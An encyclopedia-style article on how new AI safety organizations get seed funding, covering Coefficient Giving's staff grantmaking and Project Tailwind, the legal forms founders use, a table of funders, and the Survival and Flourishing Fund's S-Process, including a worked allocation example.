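# Seed funding for new AI safety organizations

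## What seed funding means for an AI safety organization, and who provides it

Seed funding is the first outside money that lets a new organization start work. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, it usually comes as a grant from a foundation or a small charitable fund, and occasionally as an investment in return for shares. It pays for the founders' time, a first hire or two and some computing power before the organization has results to show. Organizations that start this way may test AI models for dangerous behavior, do technical research, work on policy or teach newcomers to the field.

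Seed funding is often small compared with what established groups receive. EA Funds, a set of charitable funds, opened a new fund for early-stage AI safety work in August 2026. In its launch announcement, it wrote that large grants to mature organizations depend on the small grants that got them started, and that organizations take time to build (EA Funds, 2026).

In 2017, founders of AI safety organizations had few places to seek funding. One was Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Another was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which began that year, made small grants to individuals and new projects, and closed in August 2026. It spent only $1.4 million in 2020, according to its *May 2021* payout report. In February 2022, the FTX Future Fund promised hundreds of millions of dollars for AI safety and related causes, according to Longterm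 Wiki's *Announcing the Future Fund*, but the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed later that year. The recent growth in funding has come largely from Open Philanthropy, the oldest of these funders, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, linking the change to its aim of working with more donors. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and as of September 2026 was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

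### What counts as seed funding

A research project grant pays for a defined piece of work, often at an existing institution. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funds alignment research this way. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and chose 60 projects in fields from learning theory to economics. One of the 60 belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The grant supports LawZero's design for a safer kind of AI system, but it did not fund the creation of LawZero itself.

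Career grants go to individuals. BlueDot Impact, which started as a training organization, offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to spend a fixed period moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* requires recipients who find a full-time job partway through to return the remaining money. BlueDot directs applicants who mainly want to fund a new organization to its separate Seed Grants program. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* describes Seed Grants as money for the first 6–12 months of a new project or organization.

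Growth funding helps an organization with a track record expand. For example, Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. But a large grant is not always growth funding. Coefficient Giving also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, and that grant was seed funding if nobody had funded Resolution before.

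Funders use "seed" for such different amounts that their labels do little to define seed funding. BlueDot's "Seed Grants" stop at $200,000, where Coefficient's "pre-seed" tier begins. Coefficient's "seed" tier starts at $2 million and may well be an organization's second grant.

It is harder to say whether a stipend counts as seed funding when it supports a researcher for six months of independent work and the researcher then founds an organization. Something close to this has happened more than once. In *Orthogonal*, Leake announced a new alignment research group of that name and signed the announcement as an "LTFF-funded AI alignment researcher". At the time, the group did not have the money it needed for its planned fellowship.

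In July 2022, the LTFF awarded $30,103 to Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. The grant funded nine months of safety research alongside a PhD. In ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*, the grantmakers who investigated his application and recommended the grant cited his good record of publishing research posts and his membership of a highly selective scholarship program. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023 for Apollo's startup costs, about fifty times Hobbhahn's earlier grant. Apollo had announced at its launch that it had enough "starter funding" to begin but was $1.4 million short for its first year, so it may have received other money before the Open Philanthropy grant.

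The stipend was a career grant and the startup money was seed funding, because the funders gave them for different purposes. In 2022 the LTFF was judging one person's research, while a year later Open Philanthropy had to judge a team, a budget and a plan. The recipient's legal status doesn't determine whether a grant is seed funding, since Coefficient will give "pre-seed" money to individuals who have not yet set up a legal entity, provided they are using it to develop an organization. Some grants will remain hard to classify, such as a stipend to a researcher who has some thought of founding an organization. But counting every early stipend as an organization's first grant (the earliest it receives from an outside funder) would credit small funders with launching organizations that they never assessed. Hobbhahn's stipend may still have given him the time and the publications that made the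 later application credible.

Follow-on funding is money that an organization raises after its first grant, from the same funder or a new one. Apollo later received a $2,178,700 grant for general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — General Support*. In January 2026, well over two years after its first grants, Apollo Research (2026) announced a "Seed round" from investors. Investors use that term for an early sale of shares in a company, and the company was new even though the organization was not.

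### Why revenue is a poor guide

An ordinary startup also needs money before it has much to show, but outsiders can soon judge it by whether customers pay. Rising sales persuade investors who know little about the product to buy into the next round, and eventually sales may cover the startup's costs.

Most AI safety organizations sell nothing. Coefficient Giving opened a public call for founders in September 2026, and its *Project Tailwind* asks for people who will pursue "social good that the markets won't provide on their own". Its *Frequently Asked Questions* tells applicants that nonprofits have no "increasing revenue" to show whether their work succeeds. The outcome AI safety organizations want, the absence of a catastrophe, is also close to impossible to measure, and experts in the field disagree about fundamental assumptions. Two competent grantmakers can therefore read the same papers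 from an organization's first year and disagree about whether any of the work reduced the risk.

A funder has to judge what the founders have done before, how they reason, and whether their work could believably lead to a safer outcome. It has to do so again at the next grant. A research group with excellent papers can still close when its runway (the number of months it can operate on the money it has) ends, because papers don't bring in money for salaries. Unlike a successful investor, a foundation that picks well doesn't end up with more money to give, so nothing automatically moves funds toward the grantmakers with the best judgment.

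Some safety organizations sell products or services. Apollo Research cited growing market demand for its research and model evaluations as a reason for becoming a company, and it is building tools that monitor AI coding agents. Sales of these tools will show whether customers find them useful, but they are weaker evidence that the tools reduce catastrophic risk, since a customer may be paying mainly to stop an agent from breaking its software. Coefficient similarly warns would-be founders of for-profits that revenue won't necessarily track the impact they care about.

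### The legal forms a founder meets

Most founders who want grants need to involve a charity. In the United States, this means an organization that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. Founders cannot own a charity or sell it and keep the proceeds, because the IRS's *Organizational test* requires a charity to dedicate its assets permanently to exempt purposes.

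A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that receives and administers grants for a project with no charity of its own. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes two common models. In the first, the project becomes part of the sponsor, which employs the staff, has the final say, and charges 10–15%. In the second, the project stays separate, and the sponsor passes donations on as grants and charges 4–9%. *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes one sponsor that recruits AI safety projects. The sponsor charges about 7% of spending and wants projects that spend at least $100,000 a year, which excludes the smallest ones.

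A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter requires directors to balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. The duty leaves directors wide discretion, and in an unlisted company only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce it.

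Founders will also encounter donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that let a donor give money or shares now and recommend grants later. Under the IRS definition, the charity that maintains the account legally controls the gift once it is made and the donor can only advise, so a founder's grant legally comes from that charity.

Apollo has taken more than one of these forms. It launched under the fiscal sponsorship of Rethink Priorities, a research charity, and planned to leave after 6–12 months, but had not decided on its eventual legal structure. It did not announce its move into a public benefit corporation until January 2026. The new company had to buy the nonprofit's intellectual property, so it hired an outside firm to value it and paid that price.

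### The main funders

A donor is the person who provides the money, and a funder is the body that decides on grants or pays them out. Counts of donors and funders can differ because one donor can give money to several funders. Moskovitz, for example, supplies much of Coefficient's money, $29 million of the 2026 main round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and part of the first round at Lightcone Commons.

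Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the most complete public list of funders. Manifund is also a small funder and has a platform where anyone can post a proposal. The table gives the bulletin's figures as of November 1, 2026. They cover only AI safety funding, as far as Manifund could separate it from each funder's other giving.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | May anyone apply? |
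|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Staffed foundation | $409M | $1B | Only to its open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M (estimate) | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M (target, since taken down) | No, apart from occasional calls |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M (upper limit) | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund of over a dozen donors | No figure | $100M (target) | No |
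| SFF | Organizer of funding rounds | $35M | $64M | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | Organizer of funding rounds | $0 | $45M (first round) | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund | $15M (estimate) | $40M (from private communications) | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation | $10M | $20M (estimate) | No, apart from occasional calls |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that makes grants | Almost nothing | $11M (extrapolated) | Yes |
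| GTR AI Safety Fund | German foundation's grant program | No figure | $10M (estimate) | Yes |
| Manifund | Open funding platform | $6M | $8M (extrapolated) | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the LTFF | $1.2M (as the LTFF) | $4M | Yes |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, and the second total is much less certain. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain of the large ones. It starts from a June statement that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants, but the foundation had not published a list of them by November. Macroscopic's $100 million covers all of its focus areas, including animal welfare. Even Coefficient's 2025 figure depends on which programs are counted. Manifund added up two public grant lists, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks, while Coefficient's own figure of $351 million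 covers a narrower set of programs.

Some money also appears twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot, which makes its own grants. The LTFF put about $2 million of its closing balance into the first Lightcone Commons round, so that sum appears in two rows. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid out $2.77 million through its Manifund account in the first ten months of 2026, when Manifund's platform moved about $7 million in all. Manifund thinks such overlaps should not change the overall picture much. That seems right for the total, but the overlaps matter a good deal for a row as small as Manifund's.

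The last column may be the most important one for a founder without connections. The six funders that take applications from anyone expect to give about $142 million in 2026, under 8% of the total. Coefficient's open calls add an unpublished amount. The rest goes mostly to organizations that a funder's staff or advisers identify on their own.

These totals also do not measure seed funding, because they mix first grants with career grants, research projects and very large renewals like Redwood's. Most funders do not report these categories separately, but BlueDot Impact does. Its four current programs, which cover biosecurity as well as AI, have awarded roughly $12 million, including $1.5 million in 19 Seed Grants. The table also omits some groups that specialize in new organizations, such as the incubator Halcyon Futures.

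## Foundations that decide through their own staff

At the largest funders of AI safety, paid employees look for organizations to support and decide which ones to fund. Coefficient Giving has published a detailed account of how it does this.

### How a grant moves through Coefficient Giving

A grant usually starts when a grantmaker, an employee who investigates and recommends grants, talks to a founder who looks promising. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the grantmaker then writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. At this stage, which the foundation calls "strong interest", senior staff can turn down unlikely ideas before anyone spends much time on them. A founder who has already sent a full proposal through an open application may go straight to the approval stage. Some senior staff also have a small budget for "discretionary" grants, which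 skip the standard approval process.

During the investigation, the grantmaker asks what the founder plans to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong and how the founder would use grants of different sizes. The investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the founder's time. The grantmaker may also change the plan by asking for a larger budget for one line of work and a smaller one for another, suggesting a hire the founder hadn't considered, or making the second half of the money depend on milestones. Hazell (2026) describes these options in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, drawing on two and a half years at Coefficient.

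The grantmaker then writes up the full case for approval. Under the process as first published, the case went to the grantmaker's manager and senior leadership, who usually decided within two weeks. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it had moved more decisions closer to the grantmakers who know most about each grant. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the lead grantmaker. Staff have also cut steps that caused delays. They approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

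Open Philanthropy has long favored short chains of approval. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, written in 2016 as the foundation was turning more of its attention to grantmaking, Toner argued that having few decision-makers makes it easier to fund work that lacks easily verifiable evidence. A 2017 update set a rule for program officers, the specialists who led each field. Senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to 40%, they only had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% needed only some basic checks.

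Deciding through staff suits new organizations, which have no results for a committee to check. It also means that a founder's chances depend heavily on whether one particular grantmaker takes an interest and argues for the grant internally. Hazell writes that this arguing is a big part of a grantmaker's job, because a grant can look obvious to a specialist but not to the executive who must approve it.

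Coefficient usually recommends a grant to another body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which carries out legal checks, makes the final decision and pays the grant. Over 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient has conditionally approved have gone ahead. In 2024, the median wait for payment, excluding universities, was 22 days for US nonprofits and 40 days for those elsewhere.

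Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* says an organization must legally exist and have a bank account in its own name before it can receive money, though a founder can use a fiscal sponsor instead. The organization doesn't need charitable status, but the checks are slower without it.

After payment, the grantmaker typically gets in touch about every six months to ask about progress. Formal reports are rare and are mainly for cases where the law requires them. When a renewable grant nears its end, Coefficient investigates again, focusing more on what the organization has done since the last grant. Longview Philanthropy also investigates again before each renewal, and at its check-ins it asks whether it would make the grant again.

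### Three ways in

A founder can reach a staffed foundation through an open call, which takes any idea within a broad field, or through a request for proposals on topics the foundation has chosen. Otherwise, the foundation's staff have to approach the founder, which is how most grants at these foundations start. Before it changed its name, Open Philanthropy told would-be applicants that it expected to fund "very few" uninvited proposals and might not answer them.

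The table shows what Manifund found at five staffed foundations as of November 1, 2026. All five also approach founders themselves.

| Foundation | Open call | Requests for proposals | What a founder without contacts can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Project Tailwind, for founders | Two open, for training, events and similar programs | Apply to Tailwind or to a request that fits |
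| Longview Philanthropy | None | Occasional, none open | Watch for the next request |
| Macroscopic | None | None | Email a proposal, though most get no response |
| Astralis Foundation | None | None | Email an idea, though it takes no unsolicited requests |
| Schmidt Sciences | None | Three in 2026, all closed | Watch for the next request |

Macroscopic's AI work covers misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced AI systems, so a proposal on another topic has little chance there. Astralis concentrates on Asia and Europe, and its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub. A founder in Singapore or Brussels has more reason to email it than one in San Francisco.

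Requests for proposals can be just as narrow. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* offered initial grants lasting 6 to 18 months and closed on July 2, 2026. Schmidt Sciences issued three requests, covering trustworthy AI, interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) and the safety of systems with many AI agents. It had announced no awards from them by November. Since Schmidt mainly funds academic research, its grants are more likely to support a university project than to start an organization.

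Coefficient Giving has treated new organizations differently across its requests for proposals. In 2025, it planned to spend roughly $40 million through a request for technical safety research, and it welcomed proposals to seed new research organizations. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance discouraged new organizations with broad aims and favored focused projects that could expand later. But the initial application took only about an hour, and Coefficient planned to answer every applicant. Coefficient closed that request in January 2026 so that its staff could spend more time finding gaps in the field themselves.

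Other funders can be just as hard to approach. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also makes grants, takes no unsolicited requests, although it has one open program for people who make media about AI safety. This also happens outside AI safety. The Heising-Simons Foundation, a general philanthropic foundation, discourages uninvited proposals because it has too few staff to deal with them. AI safety is also short of people to read proposals. Hazell roughly estimates that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants.

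A founder without contacts may do best to make them through a smaller funder. BlueDot Impact, for example, offers introductions to Coefficient and Longview alongside its Seed Grants.

### The search for founders

In December 2025, the head of Coefficient's AI governance and policy team published *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. It said that most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI had no significant project behind them, mainly because Coefficient and other funders "don't receive promising applications for most desirable activities". The gaps it listed included software to stop the theft of AI models, tools for detecting dangerous AI behavior in everyday use, better tracking of AI incidents, and technology for checking whether countries comply with AI treaties.

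The appeal described a remedy called "active grantmaking", in which Coefficient's staff define a project that would fill a gap, look for a suitable founder, and persuade that person to take the money and build it. The founder can adapt the project to their own strengths and views. This takes much more staff time than investigating applications and renewals, so the appeal's immediate purpose was to hire recruiters to headhunt founders.

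Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, also wrote that the team had been somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. Yet Hazell regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them. Both accounts can be true if applications cluster in a few popular areas and leave others empty. The number of applications also depends on the funder's policies, as well as on the supply of founders. A funder that says it will support very few uninvited proposals, and discourages new organizations with broad aims, should expect fewer people to apply.

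Project Tailwind, the public call that Coefficient Giving opened in September 2026, partly corrects this. It offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million. *About Project Tailwind* asks for "philanthropic founders", meaning entrepreneurs who care more about solving a large problem than making a large profit. The foundation is also paying a bounty for successful referrals, starting a talent scout program, doing more direct outreach and holding pitch days with partners.

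Coefficient Giving is particularly interested in people who have built complex or security-critical systems, done deep research in machine learning, audited or attacked systems to find their weaknesses, or founded companies. It also values skill in communicating and spotting talent. The list does not include previous work in AI safety, which should help capable people from outside the field. Coefficient thinks many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects.

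A founder first sends in a short submission. Coefficient invites promising candidates to write a proposal that covers their track record, relevant abilities and vision for the project. The best candidates then have a short pitch meeting with the team, and especially strong ones may go directly to the meeting. Coefficient aims to decide quickly afterwards and to pay soon after that. It advises founders to talk first to anyone already working on the problem. It will also consider proposals for a new team inside an existing organization.

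Coefficient automatically filters out submissions that don't directly concern catastrophic risks from AI or that its software identifies as AI-generated. It says it doesn't expect to answer every submission and may stop accepting them if too many arrive. These rules save scarce staff time, but a founder who hears nothing can't tell whether the filter mistook their own writing for AI-generated text or a grantmaker read the idea and disliked it.

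### Resolution and the value of a reputation

Coefficient's largest technical AI safety grant went to an organization that was about a month old. Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent, launched in June 2026 to do alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported that the nonprofit had a $160 million commitment by July 10, which Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

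According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient committed $108 million outright. The remaining $52 million depends on successful hiring and how much computing power Resolution needs. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient is the only initial funder, and Resolution plans to raise larger sums from several sources if its early research succeeds.

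The organization had no track record, but its founders did. Geoffrey Irving had been chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where he helped develop the now-standard method of training AI models on human judgments of their answers. Daniel Murfet had given up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a small alignment group. Other members of Timaeus joined them, as did others from the institute's alignment team, which had already run a £30 million program of research grants. Coefficient was therefore backing groups of people who had worked together before, which is less risky than the term "new organization" suggests.

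A founder's reputation also helps a funder predict who else will join a research organization. Resolution hoped to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and it cited its leaders' scientific reputation as a reason to expect outstanding theorists to join. Unlike an older organization, it had no past hires to support this prediction. By making part of the grant depend on hiring, Coefficient avoided staking the full sum on it.

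Coefficient seems to have applied the same reasoning when it approved $10 million in 12 days. The money will help Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The medal is excellent evidence that mathematicians will listen to him, but much weaker evidence that he can run an institute.

A funder can't tell from a reputation whether the plan will work, either. Resolution intends to pursue several lines of theory and experiment at once and have AI systems do much of the research. Its founders wrote that all of these lines "could fail", and that they are not confident the automation will work in time. Toner accepted this kind of uncertainty in an early account of the foundation's approach, writing that the foundation didn't want to worry too much about whether an idea looked strong when the person or organization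 behind it was strong enough.

Founders without a reputation have sometimes received funding too, though in far smaller grants. Hazell quotes Berger on the program that became MATS, which trains newcomers to do AI safety research. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some students connected with a Stanford group. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now takes around 100 people at a time. Berger chose this example because it turned out well, so it can't be used to estimate how often such grants fail. It does show that the foundation has been willing to take a small risk on unknown people.

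A very large grant to well-known researchers may also make it harder for other new organizations to recruit experienced people. Resolution acknowledged that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams already limits how much funders can spend, and that it might worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. The $108 million includes a small budget for grants to researchers elsewhere, but those grants don't replace potential cofounders who have taken jobs at Resolution.

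### Whose ideas get funded

A permanent staff's main advantage is that it can stay with an organization for years. Coefficient helped Redwood Research get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, before the even larger renewal of 2026. Few other funders could have given that much or known Redwood as well. Grantmakers who have watched a group since its first year know things about it that they couldn't learn from an application.

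Grantmakers who search for founders tend to find people they already know. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (Kim, 2026) describes active grantmaking as a grantmaker having an idea and then looking through their own network for someone to carry it out, which works only if the right person is in that network. Sometimes the grantmaker persuades someone to apply, then finds during the evaluation that they are a poor fit and has to turn them down. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, by the founders of a public database of AI safety funding, likewise describes established funders as best suited to large grants, repeat grantees and people already in their networks. Early-stage work often falls outside these categories.

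Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* lists ideas, each endorsed by a grantmaker who wants to fund a solution. Founders don't have to follow the list. The foundation describes it as far from complete, says it would be excited to fund many other ideas, and expects the best founders to have strong opinions of their own.

That is a fair reply to the charge that Coefficient only wants people to carry out its plans. It is less convincing on judgment, because the same staff who wrote the list will decide whether an unlisted idea is better. A founder who thinks those staff have misunderstood the problem has to convince them in a short proposal and a short meeting. Tailwind's first grants will be a useful test, particularly how many go to unlisted ideas from people Coefficient's staff had never met.

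Kim proposes that grantmakers judge separately whether a project is worth doing and whether the applicant can do it, instead of deciding both together as they do now. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, already does something like this. It pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, even if the author doesn't want to lead the project, and then helps find a leader and connect the project with funders. This approach brings in ideas from outside a foundation's staff and gives capable founders who have no plan of their own a project to lead.

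This much investigation may also be unnecessary. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruiting post for Coefficient, argued that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated applications for SFF, replied that SFF hires people for a month or two to move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if SFF's approach works.

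A Coefficient team leader replied that good groups stay short of money for several reasons. Some want funders other than Coefficient, some would spend the extra money in ways that fall below its standard, and others are waiting for staff to have time to reassess them. The leader added that new staff would in any case spend much of their time working out what the field lacks and finding founders to provide it, which takes far longer than responding to applications. By this argument, permanent staff are most valuable for helping create new organizations. The argument is a weaker defense of long investigations into founders who already have a team and a plan.

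## Funding rounds that combine several evaluators' rankings

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends tens of millions of dollars a year without a permanent staff of grantmakers. For each round, it recruits a new group of evaluators, called "Recommenders", to read the applications and judge how much each applicant should get. SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who is still its main donor. It calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organizes the applications and evaluations while donors provide the money.

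The evaluators often disagree about which applicants deserve any funding. SFF combines their opinions into one set of grants using a method called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process".

### How the S-Process moves money

Each evaluator gives an application a marginal value function, a curve that shows how much good the next dollar would do once the applicant has received a given amount. The simplest curve needs only two numbers: the value of the first dollar and the amount at which further dollars add nothing. For example, a two-person team might make excellent use of its first $50,000 but have no use for more than $1 million. The funder draws a similar curve for each evaluator to show how much it values letting that evaluator direct the next dollar.

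Software then hands out the money in steps. At each step, it finds the evaluator the funder currently values most and gives a small sum to the applicant that evaluator currently values most. Both values then fall a little, and the software repeats the step until the budget runs out. An applicant's value depends on everything it has received so far, so one evaluator doesn't pay again for what another has already covered.

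Suppose a funder has $220,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ruth and Omar, equally, so each directs $110,000. The applicants are a new research lab with no results yet, a policy project and a training program. In the table, the value of an additional dollar falls in a straight line from the first dollar to the point where more money adds nothing.

| Applicant | Ruth's curve | Omar's curve | S-Process grant | Grant if the values were averaged |
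|---|---|---|---|---|
| New research lab | Starts at 10, zero at $200,000 | Always zero | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Policy project | Always zero | Starts at 10, zero at $200,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Training program | Starts at 6, zero at $120,000 | Starts at 6, zero at $120,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |

Ruth funds the lab first. The value she places on its next dollar drops by 1 for every $20,000 it receives, and after $80,000 it has dropped to 6, the same value she gives the training program's first dollar. Omar reaches the same point after giving $80,000 to the policy project. Each has $30,000 left and gives $20,000 to their favorite and $10,000 to the training program. Both then value the next dollar at 5, whether it goes to their favorite or to the training program.

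The funder can give more influence to the evaluator it trusts more. If its curve for Ruth started at 10 and its curve for Omar at 5, each falling by 1 for every $20,000 directed, Ruth would direct the first $100,000 alone and $160,000 in total. The lab would then get $120,000, the policy project $60,000 and the training program $40,000. Ruth can't increase her own influence by multiplying all her numbers by ten, because the software only compares her values with each other.

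The evaluators and the funder adjust their curves as they talk, and they can rerun the calculation as often as they like. The funder also doesn't have to follow the result. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), funders can make grants that the process did not endorse.

### Why one enthusiast is enough

The last column of the table shows what would happen if the software averaged the two evaluators' values before spending anything. The training program would start at 6 and the other two applicants at 5, because each of those two has one evaluator who sees no value in it. The training program would receive three times as much as under the S-Process. With a budget of only $20,000, it would receive everything under averaging and nothing under the S-Process. The difference grows with the number of evaluators. If one out of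 six loved the lab and the other five saw no value in it, its average would start below 2.

SFF says it designed the system to favor applicants that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over those that every evaluator is excited to fund. It also says the grants don't represent the evaluators' average opinion.

Evaluators are likely to disagree about an unproven organization because it has no results to judge. One evaluator may know the founders' work and support the organization, while several others who don't know the work are skeptical. At a staffed foundation, the supporter has to persuade whoever approves the grant. In the S-Process, the supporter controls a share of the money, as long as the funder generally trusts their judgment.

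The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2025 round allows a rough check on how much this matters. SFF added a simulated evaluator, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose curves were the average of those of the twelve real evaluators. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down each of the round's 88 grants by who recommended it. The simulated evaluator allocated nothing to 57 of them. Its largest sums went to FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, all already well known in the field. AI Safety Camp, by contrast, got its entire $200,000 from one of the round's three panels of evaluators, and 29 other grants were also backed by only one panel.

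The figure of 57 somewhat overstates the effect, because the simulated evaluator directed only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended. With more money, it would have funded organizations lower on its list. Still, a round based entirely on averages would probably have given less to the organizations that only a few evaluators wanted to fund.

### Bigger rounds than SFF expected

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes an estimate before each round, and its recent estimates have been much too low. The table combines totals from *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* with the fund's figures for the two latest years.

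| Round | Estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, first half | $10M | $21M |
| 2023, second half | $9–21M | $21.3M |
| 2024 | $5–15M | $19.9M |
| 2025 | $10–20M | $34.9M |
| 2026 Main Round | $14–28M | $63.6M |

The division of the money has been just as hard to predict. In 2025, SFF had a Main Track with six evaluators and two specialized tracks with three each. The Freedom Track was for projects that prevent AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track was for projects that use AI to help people with little power. SFF expected each specialized track to direct $2–4 million. The three Freedom evaluators directed $13.99 million, almost as much as the six Main Track evaluators' $14.97 million, while the Fairness evaluators directed $1.8 million. Evaluators often supported applications outside their own track. Across the whole round, SFF recommended $11.82 million for applications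 that targeted freedom, alone or together with fairness, so at least $2 million of the Freedom evaluators' money went to applications that didn't target it.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned $10–20 million for the Main Track and again $2–4 million for each of the other tracks. It also planned three separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, which aren't part of the Main Round's total. The final list for the Main Round has 115 grants totaling $63.13 million, but SFF expects to distribute slightly more, $63.64 million. There was a similar gap in 2025 because some applicants had already received more in Speculation Grants than the round later recommended for them. Speculation Grants are fast grants that one person makes from a personal budget.

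When SFF called for applications, it named Tallinn as the round's only funder. In the end, the round included $34.1 million from Tallinn and $29.0 million from Moskovitz, and either amount alone exceeded the top of the estimate. About $9.0 million of Tallinn's share is in matching pledges, which SFF pays only if the recipient also raises money elsewhere.

The two donors divided their money differently. Tallinn contributed to all 115 grants and Moskovitz to 70. Dovetail, a small research group, received $1 million from Moskovitz and $19,000 from Tallinn. Tallinn promised up to $2.2 million to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, while Moskovitz promised it nothing. An applicant therefore benefits from a second donor even within the same round, because that donor may trust different evaluators.

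The total includes more than seed funding. SFF doesn't separate first grants from renewals, and the amounts range from $4,000 to $3.68 million. Some of the money goes to causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified 86% of that year's money as AI funding, and the 2026 list includes longevity research and a think tank on family life.

SFF accepts applications only from charities, incorporated companies and projects with a fiscal sponsor, so an individual researcher must find a sponsor before applying. Many of the 2026 grants go through sponsors. Ashgro, for example, receives six on behalf of projects such as AI Safety Camp.

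The evaluators' curves continue beyond the funder's budget, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can work out what the evaluators would have funded with more money. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists these extra recommendations for other donors. An organization that just missed a grant can still benefit from the evaluators' work.

### The strain on evaluators

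Applicants normally enter a round by winning a Speculation Grant, and every evaluator must at least skim each application that has won one. There were about 200 applications in 2026, up from about 120 the year before, and SFF told evaluators to expect about 30 hours of work. If evaluators spent none of that time in meetings, they would have about nine minutes per application.

In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), one of the six Main Track evaluators wrote that the required tasks had taken much longer than 30 hours. One task was to score 150 to 200 applications from 0 to 4 in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. The software was full of bugs and sometimes deleted changes. The applications were so long that the evaluator thought they had read none in full, and other evaluators often worked from AI summaries. The evaluator also complained of confusing new eligibility rules, some of them meant to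 limit how much of the money went to advocacy.

The most worrying complaint was about the evaluators' curves. One experienced evaluator's curves initially gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed them after the critic objected. A commenter from the same round, who suspected that this was about them, thought the figure made more sense in context but agreed with the criticism overall. Evaluators who misunderstand their curves can send money to places they never meant to fund, and the software cannot detect the mistake. The critic thought most such errors were subtler than this one.

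Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF's software and operations, conceded in the comments that its software did not consistently meet a high standard. According to its records, one of the critic's notes had reverted to an earlier version and three others had lost text. SFC planned to interview evaluators and improve its tools and processes after the round.

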